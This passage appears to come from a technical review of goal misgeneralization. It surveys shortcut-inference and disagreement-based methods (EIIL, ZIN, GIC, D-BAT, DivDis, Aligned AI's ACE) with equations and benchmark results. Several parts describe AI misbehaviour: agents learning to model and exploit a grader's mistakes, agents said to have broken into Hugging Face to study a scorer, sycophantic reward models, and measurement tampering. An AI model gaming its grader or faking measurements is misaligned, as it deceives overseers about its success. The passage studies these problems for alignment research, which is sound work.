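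These failures do less harm when a person reads the inferred groups than when a program retrains on them. If colour is the intended feature, a reference model that follows colour will disagree with the label on digits whose colour doesn't match their label. EIIL treats these digits as evidence that colour is unreliable, but an inspector who knows that colour is the intended feature would see them as mislabelled. The theorem allows this because the inspector's knowledge of the goal is not in the data. However, the inspector can use that knowledge only after the groups have revealed the two candidate features.

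### What breaks the tie

Group inference works on many datasets, so it must rely on a further assumption to choose between the two accounts. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL, JTT and Learning from Failure assume that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the shortcut. XRM assumes much the same of its twin networks. The usual justification is that the shortcut is simpler than the goal, so a network learns it first.

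Knowing that the labels are always right can also show which feature is the intended one. In Waterbirds, the bird determines every label, so a designer who knows this can rule out the background after seeing one picture whose label doesn't match it. In the coloured digits, the intended feature itself disagrees with the label in 15% or 25% of cases, so a mismatch doesn't rule a feature out. This is why the previous section's requirement for correct labels matters so much. However, correct labels don't help when the shortcut always matches them too, as in the original CoinRun levels.

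Lin and colleagues' own remedy uses side information, an extra variable $Z$ that comes with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that sorts examples into environments using only $Z$. It looks for the division that makes the model's features least stable, while the model looks for features that stay stable under every such division:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\;R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k}\big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

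Here $R$ is the average loss of a classifier $\omega$ that uses the representation $\Phi$, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is its loss in environment $k$. Each $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. If these classifiers do better than the shared classifier $\omega$, the features mean different things in different environments, and the model is penalized.

The method identifies the intended features under two main conditions, along with some technical assumptions. Let $H$ measure the remaining uncertainty about the label. Then

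$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\ \text{ for every }\rho,\qquad H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\ \text{ for some }\rho$$

The first condition requires that $Z$ add no information about the label once the intended features are known. The second requires that, for each shortcut $X_s^k$, there be some way of dividing the data by $Z$ so that the shortcut's link to the label differs between environments. Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary. They also show that a method that can assign each example to any environment, such as EIIL, violates the first. It could put all the examples with one label in the same environment, which would make even the intended feature look unstable.

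In the simulated data, ZIN used time as its side information and came within a point of the method with known environments in every setting. Results on real data depended on the choice of side information, $Z$. In a CelebA test where the task was to recognize smiling and the shortcut was gender, the worst accuracy was 47.6% both for ordinary training and for ZIN with one other attribute, such as "young" or "eyeglasses", as $Z$. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, against 75.0% for invariant learning that used the gender labels. In a task that classified land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5% on a new continent). Climate partly determines what grows on the land, so it breaks the first condition.

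Records of an agent's training also contain side information, such as the date or source of each task and who graded each episode. The grader's identity could be useful because a proxy like flattering the grader's tastes should vary from grader to grader. But if some graders are stricter than others, the grader's identity affects the reward directly and the first condition fails. In CoinRun the second condition fails because the coin was at the end of the level in every batch of levels.

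### Comparing two datasets

Another way to break the tie is to look at a second dataset in which the groups have a different mix. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, call their method GIC, for group inference via data comparison. It trains a classifier to produce a guess $\hat y_s$ at the value of the shortcut for each example. The guess should go closely with the label $y$ in the training data, and its link to the label should be different in the comparison data:

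$$\max_{\mathbf w}\; I(y^{tr};\hat y_s^{tr})+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y^{tr}\mid\hat y_s^{tr})\,\|\,P(y^{c}\mid\hat y_s^{c})\big)$$

The first term is the mutual information between label and guess in the training data. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how much the label's distribution given the guess differs between the training data ($tr$) and the comparison data ($c$). In the coloured digits, suppose colour matches the label 85% of the time in training and 60% in the comparison data, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. A guess that followed colour would score about 0.15 on the second term, and a guess that followed shape would score zero. If the link between shape and label had changed in the comparison data instead, the method would have picked out shape, so the comparison data supplies the evidence that the training data lacked.

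If the comparison data has no labels, GIC uses the model's representation of each example instead. With a labelled validation set for comparison, GIC reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. Without the labels, it reached 85.4% and 89.5%. Both times, the final training step mixed pairs of examples that had the same label but different inferred shortcuts. The same step gave 82.1% and 80.6% with groups inferred from an ordinary model's errors, and 85.7% and 84.9% with EIIL's groups. Han and Zou used validation data with group labels to decide when to stop training, so their results depend on labels that XRM does not use.

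If the two datasets have the same mix of groups, the second term can't separate the shortcut from the intended feature, and GIC reduces to ordinary training. Han and Zou suggest that people without a second dataset can build one by sampling unevenly from the training data, for instance by drawing more from an ordinary model's error set. Using the error set, however, brings back the assumption that the ordinary model's errors fall where the shortcut fails.

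Of the people in CelebA whom GIC put in the wrong gender group, 91.7% were women with short hair grouped with the men, and the rest were men with long hair. The feature it inferred may be closer to hair length than to gender, so someone inspecting these groups for an unnamed shortcut would have to take care not to assume they match a familiar category such as gender.

For an agent, the comparison data could be records of its use after deployment, even without rewards. But those records must include situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. The assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic would produce useful comparison data only after the pandemic began.

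### The order in which networks learn features

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn simple patterns before complex ones, or to rely on simple ones when either would work. It is easiest to see when two features predict the label equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a dataset from 2020 in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Networks based their predictions entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the result. Larger networks and ensembles did the same.

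Recent experiments find that several kinds of network learn simpler patterns first. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports that image classifiers first use the strength of the spatial frequencies in a picture and only later how those frequencies line up. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that image generators learn relations between pairs of pixels before relations among larger sets. People show a similar bias. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to sort pictures of bugs by a simple rule that had exceptions, and small networks trained on the same sequences. The odds of moving from the rule alone to the rule with its exceptions were 2.23 times higher when the exceptions became more common over time than under the other two orderings. How long a learner keeps the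 simple rule, and so what errors it makes, depends partly on the training schedule.

Researchers define "simple" in different ways. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions that are not equivalent, including low frequency and the number of linear pieces in a function. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), which introduced a group-inference method called SPARE, calls a feature simpler if it varies less relative to its strength. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in their data, and that nature or our way of collecting data makes such patterns simple. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) is consistent with this possibility,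 since its analysis predicts that a network learns the shortcut faster when the shortcut is both common in the data and stronger than the intended feature.

Group inference methods need the reference model to learn the shortcut first, by a wide margin. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested what happens as that margin shrinks. Their examples are strings of +1s and −1s. The intended feature is a function of some positions in the string, the shortcut is a function of other positions, and the two agree in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. A parity function is the product of the values at its positions, and it becomes much harder to learn as the number of positions grows. A network can learn a staircase function one term at a time.

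In the parity data, the shortcut used 4 positions and the intended feature used 10. Networks learned the shortcut early and the intended feature much later, and both JTT and SPARE identified the minority examples well. With staircase functions of 7 and 14 terms, networks learned both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues scored each method's inferred minority group $A$ against the true one $B$ by dividing their overlap by their union, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. On the staircase data and on a harder image dataset, the score never reached 0.5, and retraining on the inferred groups did not improve worst-group accuracy.

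An error set that scores below 0.5 can still be useful. By the figures given earlier, JTT's error set on Waterbirds scores only about 0.32, yet JTT improved worst-group accuracy there. The failure to improve after retraining is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the low score. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the common benchmarks are biased towards shortcuts much simpler than the intended feature. If so, JTT's success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that it would work on proxies as complex as the goals they stand in for.

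They also explain why a learned shortcut delays the intended feature. Suppose a network has learned the shortcut alone and answers with confidence $\lambda$. Training pushes on each example in proportion to how unsure the network is of the right answer. That is $1-\lambda$ for the majority examples, a share $\lambda$ of the data, and $\lambda$ for the minority examples, a share $1-\lambda$. The total push towards the intended feature is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, against $\tfrac12$ for a network that is merely guessing, so the shortcut multiplies it by

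$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This is 0.36 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.19 at $\lambda=0.95$. The slowdown starts earlier for simpler shortcuts. The network in the experiments eventually learned the intended feature even at $\lambda=0.99$ when it had unlimited data.

### Shortcuts more complex than the goal

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account in which the simpler feature does not always win. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A model $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe and leaves an average of $D(p)$ extra bits to pay for each example it predicts imperfectly. With $N$ examples, the learner prefers

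$$\hat p_N=\arg\min_{p}\big[L(p)+N\,D(p)\big]$$

With few examples the first term dominates, and the learner prefers a simple model. As $N$ grows, accuracy matters more. A learner switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex and more accurate intended feature when

$$N=\frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{intended}}}$$

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.3 bits per example, and the intended feature takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 bits per example. The switch to the intended feature comes at 3,600 examples, where the two totals are equal.

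The same reasoning applies to a shortcut that is more complex than the intended feature but predicts the training labels better. The learner then starts with the intended feature and switches to the shortcut once it has enough data. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with handwritten digits. Each digit had a colour that correlated with its label, which served as the simple shortcut. It could also carry a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which predicted the label well but was useful only if a network memorized the patterns. In the first case, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the second, their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then fell as they switched to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings.

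This is strong evidence for the account in a toy setting where the researchers designed the features to be separable. Marty and colleagues expect learners to blend features when several are partly predictive, and even in their own experiments the networks shifted gradually around the predicted switching point.

In the second case, the intended feature is simpler than the watermark. A reference model stopped early would therefore rely on the intended feature and make errors on the examples where that feature doesn't match the label. Retraining on those examples would push the next model towards the watermark. EIIL made the same kind of mistake on the digits when colour was the intended feature.

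### Whether proxy goals are simple

In CoinRun, the proxy looks simpler than the goal. An agent that goes right can ignore the coin and use similar movements in every level, while an agent that pursues the coin has to find a small object and plan a route to it. A formatting cue in a prompt is also simpler than a judgement about whether the question needs a web search. If proxies are usually simpler than the goals, a partly trained agent should follow the proxy in the rare episodes where it fails, and its errors should point to the proxy.

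Two things weaken this inference from examples. First, not every known proxy is simpler than the goal. In Keys and Chests, an agent has to spot small objects and walk to them whether it values keys or chests, and the key-collecting agent probably learned its proxy because keys were scarce in training. Second, researchers planted many of the known proxies and noticed others because the behaviour was easy to describe. An agent that followed a complicated proxy would be harder to catch, so the known cases would lean towards simple proxies even if most proxies were not simple.

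Pretraining may also make the intended goal easy to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest, as an untested implication of the theory, that a model that has seen diverse data has already learned part of what complex features require. If pretraining reduced the bits needed for the intended feature in the example above from 1,000 to 200, the learner would switch to it at 400 examples instead of 3,600. If the feature needed fewer than 100 bits, the learner would never prefer the shortcut.

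The tool-use experiment from Yang and colleagues is a reason not to rely on this assumption. Their 7-billion-parameter model could surely tell a mathematics problem from a factual question, yet it learned to search when it saw the cue. Qiu and colleagues' work suggests how this can happen. They found that networks learn the shortcut and the intended feature in largely separate sets of neurons, and that the shortcut's neurons persist after the network has learned the intended feature. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data improves performance on the worst group, mostly by reducing the weight on the shortcut's neurons. So a network can represent the intended feature well and still base its answers on the shortcut. Pretraining could also make some proxies easier to learn, since a model trained on a great deal of text about people has already learned much about what they like to hear.

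Some proxies may be more complex than the intended goal because they require a model of the overseer. An agent that aims to produce whatever its grader will approve has to learn what the grader checks and overlooks, which seems harder than learning the task. But this proxy predicts the reward better wherever the grader makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the grader is wrong in 1% of episodes, in a predictable way. If the agent pursues the intended goal, encoding those mistakes takes about 0.08 bits per episode. If a model of the grader takes 4,000 more bits to describe than the intended goal and predicts every reward, then under the compression account the proxy becomes the better fit after about 50,000 episodes. Advanced systems train on far more data than toy classifiers, so this case may become more common as training grows. According to METR's reconstruction, the main motive of the OpenAI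 agents that broke into Hugging Face was to understand the scorer, which at least calls for such a model.

In that situation, an agent early in training would pursue the intended goal, and some of its recorded failures would be the grader's mistakes. As with the mistaken overseer in the previous section, an inspector might learn from these failures where the grader goes wrong, but retraining the agent on them would teach it the proxy.

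### Biases in reward models

The best measurements of how complex such biases are in practice come from reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers use these scores as rewards in further training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for biases in five reward models and examined which biases a simple correction could remove.

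For each bias, they wrote pairs of answers that differed only in the suspected respect. They then took the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two sets of answers as a direction $\mathbf p$, normalized to length 1. To correct the model, they removed the component along this direction from its activation $\mathbf h$ before it produced a score:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}}=\mathbf h-\alpha(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

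With $\alpha=1$ the component disappears entirely. If a bias lies mostly along one direction, this should remove the bias and leave the rest of the model's judgement intact.

The correction worked fairly well for answer length. In mathematics problems, the oldest model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, which is about chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was wordy. The correction lowered the figure for wordy answers to 46.6%. Newer models had the opposite bias, perhaps because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. One chose the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. The correction raised the figure for wordy answers to 75.5%.

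The correction also removed most of the penalty for expressing uncertainty. An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered the models' accuracy on correct answers by an average of 22.6 points. The preference for answers in certain positions shrank only partly, and for some models the change was not significant. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

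Sycophancy was hard to correct. When Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question, the reward models favoured a wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly. The table gives results on BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, before and after the researchers removed the direction for agreement. The right-hand column covers questions the models otherwise got wrong, where following the user helps.

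| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion, before / after | Follows a right suggestion, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% / 16.0% | 57.0% / 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% / 17.7% | 35.9% / 16.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% / 30.2% | 65.9% / 26.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% / 52.4% | 78.0% / 19.6% |
| DeBERTa | 68.7% / 64.6% | 41.2% / 34.2% |

In every model, the correction reduced agreement with both right and wrong suggestions, and it reduced agreement with right ones more. On grade-school mathematics, though, one model followed wrong suggestions more often after the correction (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and right ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, so a direction that represents agreement also carries information the model needs.

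The researchers call biases like length "low-complexity" and biases like sycophancy "high-complexity", but they define these by whether the correction works on them, not by whether a network learns them early. A model might quickly learn a rule as short as "agree with the user" and still hold it in a form that is hard to remove. The study therefore doesn't show that an error set would miss sycophancy. It does show that a proxy can be simple to state and yet share its internal representation with the intended judgement, which is a problem for any method that expects the two to separate cleanly. A later section covers a method that looks for unnamed biases in a model's weight changes and makes a related assumption, that the bias is surprising and low-rank.

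The correction also requires someone to name the bias first, because someone has to write the pairs of answers. Fein and colleagues found a less obvious bias when they scored 4,800 answers with each reward model and measured how typical each answer was of the writing of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. A policy trained on such rewards could learn to write in the style of a particular model. Someone reading that policy's failures would probably find nothing wrong with the prose and have little reason to compare it with the output of ten other systems.

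## Looking for cases where rival goals disagree

If a proxy goal agrees with the intended goal throughout training, as in the original CoinRun levels, there are no informative errors to collect. For such cases, researchers have instead trained several models that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers on new, unlabelled ones. A person then judges some of the examples on which the models differ.

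Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One model could sort the pictures by animal and another by background, and both would be right on every training picture. The correct label for one picture of a cow in a desert would show which model to keep. The training labels alone cannot show this, as Lin and colleagues' theorem implies, so the missing information has to come from the new picture and a person's label for it.

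### Training a second model to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. With two possible labels, it works as follows:

1. Train a model $h_1$ on the labelled examples in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second model $h_2$ on the same labelled examples, and add a penalty whenever it agrees with $h_1$ on a separate set of unlabelled examples.
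3. Average the two models' answers, or use a few labelled examples from the new setting to choose one of them.

The second step minimizes

$$\frac1N\Big(\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal L(h_2(x),y)+\alpha\sum_{\tilde x}\mathcal A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)\Big),\qquad \mathcal A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss on the $N$ labelled examples, $\tilde x$ is an unlabelled example, and $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ assigns to label 0. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would disagree if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Suppose $h_1$ assigns a 90% probability to an unlabelled picture showing a cow. If $h_2$ also assigns 90% to cow, the penalty is 1.71. If $h_2$ assigns 90% to camel, the penalty falls to 0.20.

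The second model can't reverse all of its answers, because it still has to classify the labelled pictures correctly. If $h_1$ relies on the background, $h_2$ can satisfy both demands by relying on the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which colour and shape both match the label in every training example and $h_1$ uses only colour. The best $h_2$ then uses only shape, if the unlabelled examples are spread evenly over the combinations missing from training, in which colour and shape conflict.

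The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and for whichever of two D-BAT models had the higher validation accuracy. The unlabelled examples came from the same distribution as the test data in the middle column and from a different one in the last column.

| Dataset | Unlabelled data like the test data: ordinary / D-BAT | Other unlabelled data: ordinary / D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% / 90.2% | 27.1% / 90.1% |
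| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9% / 94.8% | 52.9% / 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% / 73.3% | 50.0% / 58.0% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% / 93.1% | 80.3% / 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% / 88.7% | not tested |
| Household objects in a new style | 50.4% / 51.1% | 51.7% / 51.7% |

In the first three datasets, the shortcut matched the label in every training example, so JTT would have had nothing useful to collect. D-BAT's gains are large on those datasets, small on Waterbirds and negligible on the household objects, where no single shortcut dominates. For the cars and trucks, the choice of unlabelled pictures made a large difference. When these showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, accuracy was only eight points above chance.

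Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen unlabelled set can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, $h_2$ can agree with $h_1$ on the training pictures and disagree on the unlabelled ones without learning anything about the animal.

### What the person supplies

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads, each of which gives its own answer. On the unlabelled data, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence instead of outright opposition. The researchers then ask for the correct labels of the few unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most. They keep the head that gets the most of these right.

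"Diversify and Disambiguate" tested its method, DivDis, on a version of Waterbirds with every minority picture removed. With two heads, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary models combined. Using the same labels to choose between two ordinary models gave only 36.0%, since neither had learned to rely on the bird. With 4 labelled examples from the new setting, DivDis did better than two methods that retrained on 128.

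The person judges a concrete case, such as "this is a cow", without having to suspect or identify the background as a factor. Reading an error set is harder because the reader has to work out what hundreds of examples have in common. The judgments must be correct, but there are few enough that the person can spend a long time on each.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test of this kind from Aligned AI, a company in Oxford. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The designers might have wanted the system to classify expressions or to read the text, and it could learn which from a person's label for one smiling face marked "SAD". That label would also settle how to classify every other picture on which the two goals disagree, whereas a person's answer about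 an unusual picture normally settles only that picture.

The number of verdicts depends on the number of candidates. A yes-or-no verdict has two outcomes, so $m$ verdicts can distinguish at most $2^m$ candidates. For $K$ candidate goals, a person needs at least

$$m\ge\lceil\log_2K\rceil$$

To be sure of singling out one of eight candidates, the person therefore needs at least three verdicts. Three are enough if each case splits the remaining candidates evenly. If the first case divides them six against two, the person may need four. If each case separates only one candidate from the others, the person may need seven, and will need about 4.4 on average when the candidates are equally likely. Ten verdicts would be enough for a thousand candidates if each case split the remaining ones almost evenly.

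This arithmetic assumes that one of the candidates is right. With even splits, the eight candidates' answers to the three cases cover all eight possible patterns, so any three verdicts will match exactly one candidate, even if the person decides by flipping a coin. That candidate therefore needs testing on new cases. A candidate that is right on only half of all new cases has about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. Even when one candidate is right, a person who is wrong 5% of the time has a 14% chance of making at least one mistake in three verdicts, and without extra verdicts to catch it, a single mistake selects the wrong candidate.

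No number of verdicts from the person can distinguish two candidate goals that give the same answer in every available case. The verdicts can show which goal is right, but not which goal a particular agent has learned. To find that out, an engineer would have to check what the agent does in the cases where the goals disagree.

### Aligned AI's result on CoinRun

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues claimed to have done this for the CoinRun agent with Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

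The ACE agent trained with the usual reward on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, moving mainly right and saving images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and picked the one that showed success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the matching reward function.

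The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels. They also trained a "prudent" agent to maximize the average of the two candidates, which didn't require deciding between them. Their baseline moved or jumped to the right at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
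| ACE with one verdict | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement, referring to the gain over the baseline. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on random coin positions with the true reward, so we can't tell how many of these misses come from the wrong goal and how many from dying on the way. In one level, though, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the success rates are.

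Kahn (2023) reported in the Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that the agent needed about 50 examples. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many and that the company wanted agents to find the right objective the first time they met unfamiliar data. The figure of 50 includes the levels from which ACE inferred the two candidate objectives, but not the 100,000 further training steps on the new kind of level. Kahn also wrote that ACE tests which objective best accounts for the new data, but in the published experiment a person made that choice, and the new data contained no rewards that could have settled it.

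Outsiders could do little to check the claim in 2023. Armstrong and colleagues called ACE a proprietary algorithm, did not publish its loss function, and gave one success rate per agent without saying how many agents they had trained. Kahn reported that a patent was pending. The experiment was also easier than the real problem because Langosco and colleagues had already identified the proxy, and the new levels varied the coin's position, which is what separates the proxy from the goal.

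### The published version of ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published a loss function for ACE in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). The loss relies on the rival concepts disagreeing on at least some of the new examples. ACE pushes its models apart only on the examples where they already disagree most, whereas D-BAT does so on every unlabelled example, including those where the shortcut and the intended feature give the same answer.

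The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the candidates should disagree. For two models with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the loss on unlabelled data is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{j\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x_j,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x_j,\theta_2)\big]$$

$T_{01}$ contains the $k$ examples on which the first model is most likely to answer 0 and the second to answer 1, and $T_{10}$ contains the $k$ examples for the opposite combination. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and a bound of 10%, $k$ is 50, so ACE pushes the models to disagree on only about 100 examples.

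One experiment used the ordinary Waterbirds data, including the minority pictures, with only bird labels. The table gives bird accuracy for the head that best matched the bird, and background accuracy for the head that best matched the background. The researchers used the true test labels to match the heads.

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
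| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |

The last column matters most for finding an unanticipated proxy. With a bound of 50%, ACE produced a fairly accurate background classifier without any background labels. An inspector could test that classifier on new pictures to see what changes its answers, which identifies a shortcut more directly than reading a list of errors. With a bound of 10%, the background classifier was much less accurate, so this approach depends on choosing the bound well.

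Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data rises sharply. This worked well on synthetic data and moderately well on realistic images, but they knew the true mix rate when they chose the cut-off, which they call somewhat ad hoc. They also acknowledge that models can learn to disagree about features unrelated to the task.

The researchers also applied ACE to measurement tampering, where an agent may interfere with the measurements meant to show whether it succeeded. The model learned from trusted cases with accurate measurements, then had to tell real successes from fakes in untrusted cases, about 10% of which were fakes. On one of two datasets, ACE came within a point of the best existing method on a standard measure of how well a detector ranks real successes above fakes. On the other, it beat the simpler methods but not the best one. This test is closer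 to the problem of proxy goals, since "make the measurements look good" is a proxy for success. But the fakes were already in the unlabelled data, and the researchers had specified that the two candidates would disagree in only one direction. The 2025 experiments also used only image and text classifiers, so they do not confirm the CoinRun figures.

### Why disagreement is not enough

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies why D-BAT and DivDis succeed when they do. A large neural network can fit the training labels and still give any answers to new examples. With 100 new examples and two possible labels, $2^{100}$ sets of answers are therefore consistent with the training data. To distinguish all of these candidates, a person would have to label every example. Verdicts from a person save work only if something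 has already reduced the candidates to a short list.

Choosing candidate models that differ greatly from one another does not ensure that any of them is accurate. By Proposition 2, for any $N$ new examples with two possible labels, there is a set of $2N-1$ models in which any two agree on at most half of the examples and none is right on more than half.

A case with four pictures shows how this can happen. Suppose all four show landbirds (L), and seven models, all perfect on the training data, answer as follows, with W for waterbird:

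- WWWW
- LWLW and WLWL
- LLWW and WWLL
- LWWL and WLLW

Any two of these models agree on at most two pictures, so the set is as diverse as the condition requires. But the first model gets every picture wrong and the other six each get two right, which is no better than guessing. A person judging their answers could therefore only pick out the least bad models.

D-BAT and DivDis usually succeed with just two models, so something else must steer them towards sensible candidates. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the learner's biases, which come from its architecture and earlier training, do this. They tested the idea on Waterbirds without minority pictures and on the household objects, varying the architecture and pretraining. Even when the best of the resulting models was always chosen, the best setup beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and no setup was best on both datasets. Accuracy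 on ImageNet, the standard test of image classifiers, did not predict which setup would work.

Training more models did not help either. With the second-best setup on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four or five models. DivDis's stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%.

The choice of unlabelled data matters just as much. In a simple two-dimensional task, Benoit and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the intended rule when the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled example, and that a one-model-at-a-time version of DivDis finds it when the shortcut is wrong on half. Tests on pictures that joined digits to photographs showed the same pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. ACE's adjustable bound addresses this problem if the user can estimate the mix rate.

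The best architecture can also change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT on the same labelled photographs with two kinds of network, a simple multilayer perceptron (MLP) and ResNet18, which is designed for images. With one unlabelled set, the MLP scored 89.2% and ResNet18 scored 56.7%. With another, the MLP scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%. The researchers built the two sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens. An engineer who didn't know the proxy would have no test labels to reveal a bad combination of architecture and unlabelled data.

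Learning by disagreement relies on a version of the simplicity assumption from the previous section. The intended goal must be among the first few candidates the learner finds, though the shortcut need not be simpler than the goal, because the second model can rely on either. A goal that is very unnatural to the learner may never become a candidate.

### Supplying the situations before they occur

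All these methods need unlabelled examples in which the proxy and the goal lead to different behaviour. Researchers can easily make these for CoinRun by generating levels with the coin anywhere, but a researcher who thinks of moving the coin has nearly identified the proxy already.

Records from deployment avoid this problem because they include changes that designers did not think of, but they arrive only after the system is in use. The restaurant-booking assistant could ask its user about the first request that the pandemic made ambiguous, risking perhaps one bad booking. Waiting for such a case would be a poor plan for a system if the first one could cause irreversible harm.

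The alternative is to invent the situations, since a person can judge a case that has never happened. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* mentions detecting an ambiguity from a hypothetical, predicted image as an eventual aim. D-BAT's results suggest that invented cases need not closely resemble the real ones. Unlabelled digits from 5 to 9 in random colours were enough to teach a model to recognize the shapes of the digits from 0 to 4, but the frogs and cats were little help with cars and trucks. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) also describes training models to disagree on supplied examples as computationally demanding, which would be a serious drawback for systems that are already expensive to train.

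Engineers could probably simulate many ordinary variations for an advanced system, such as new users, tools and kinds of task, and look for those that candidate reward models score differently. This could expose a proxy like the needless searches in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because a generator that varies formatting can easily produce mathematics questions with the formatting cue, even if its designers don't suspect the cue.

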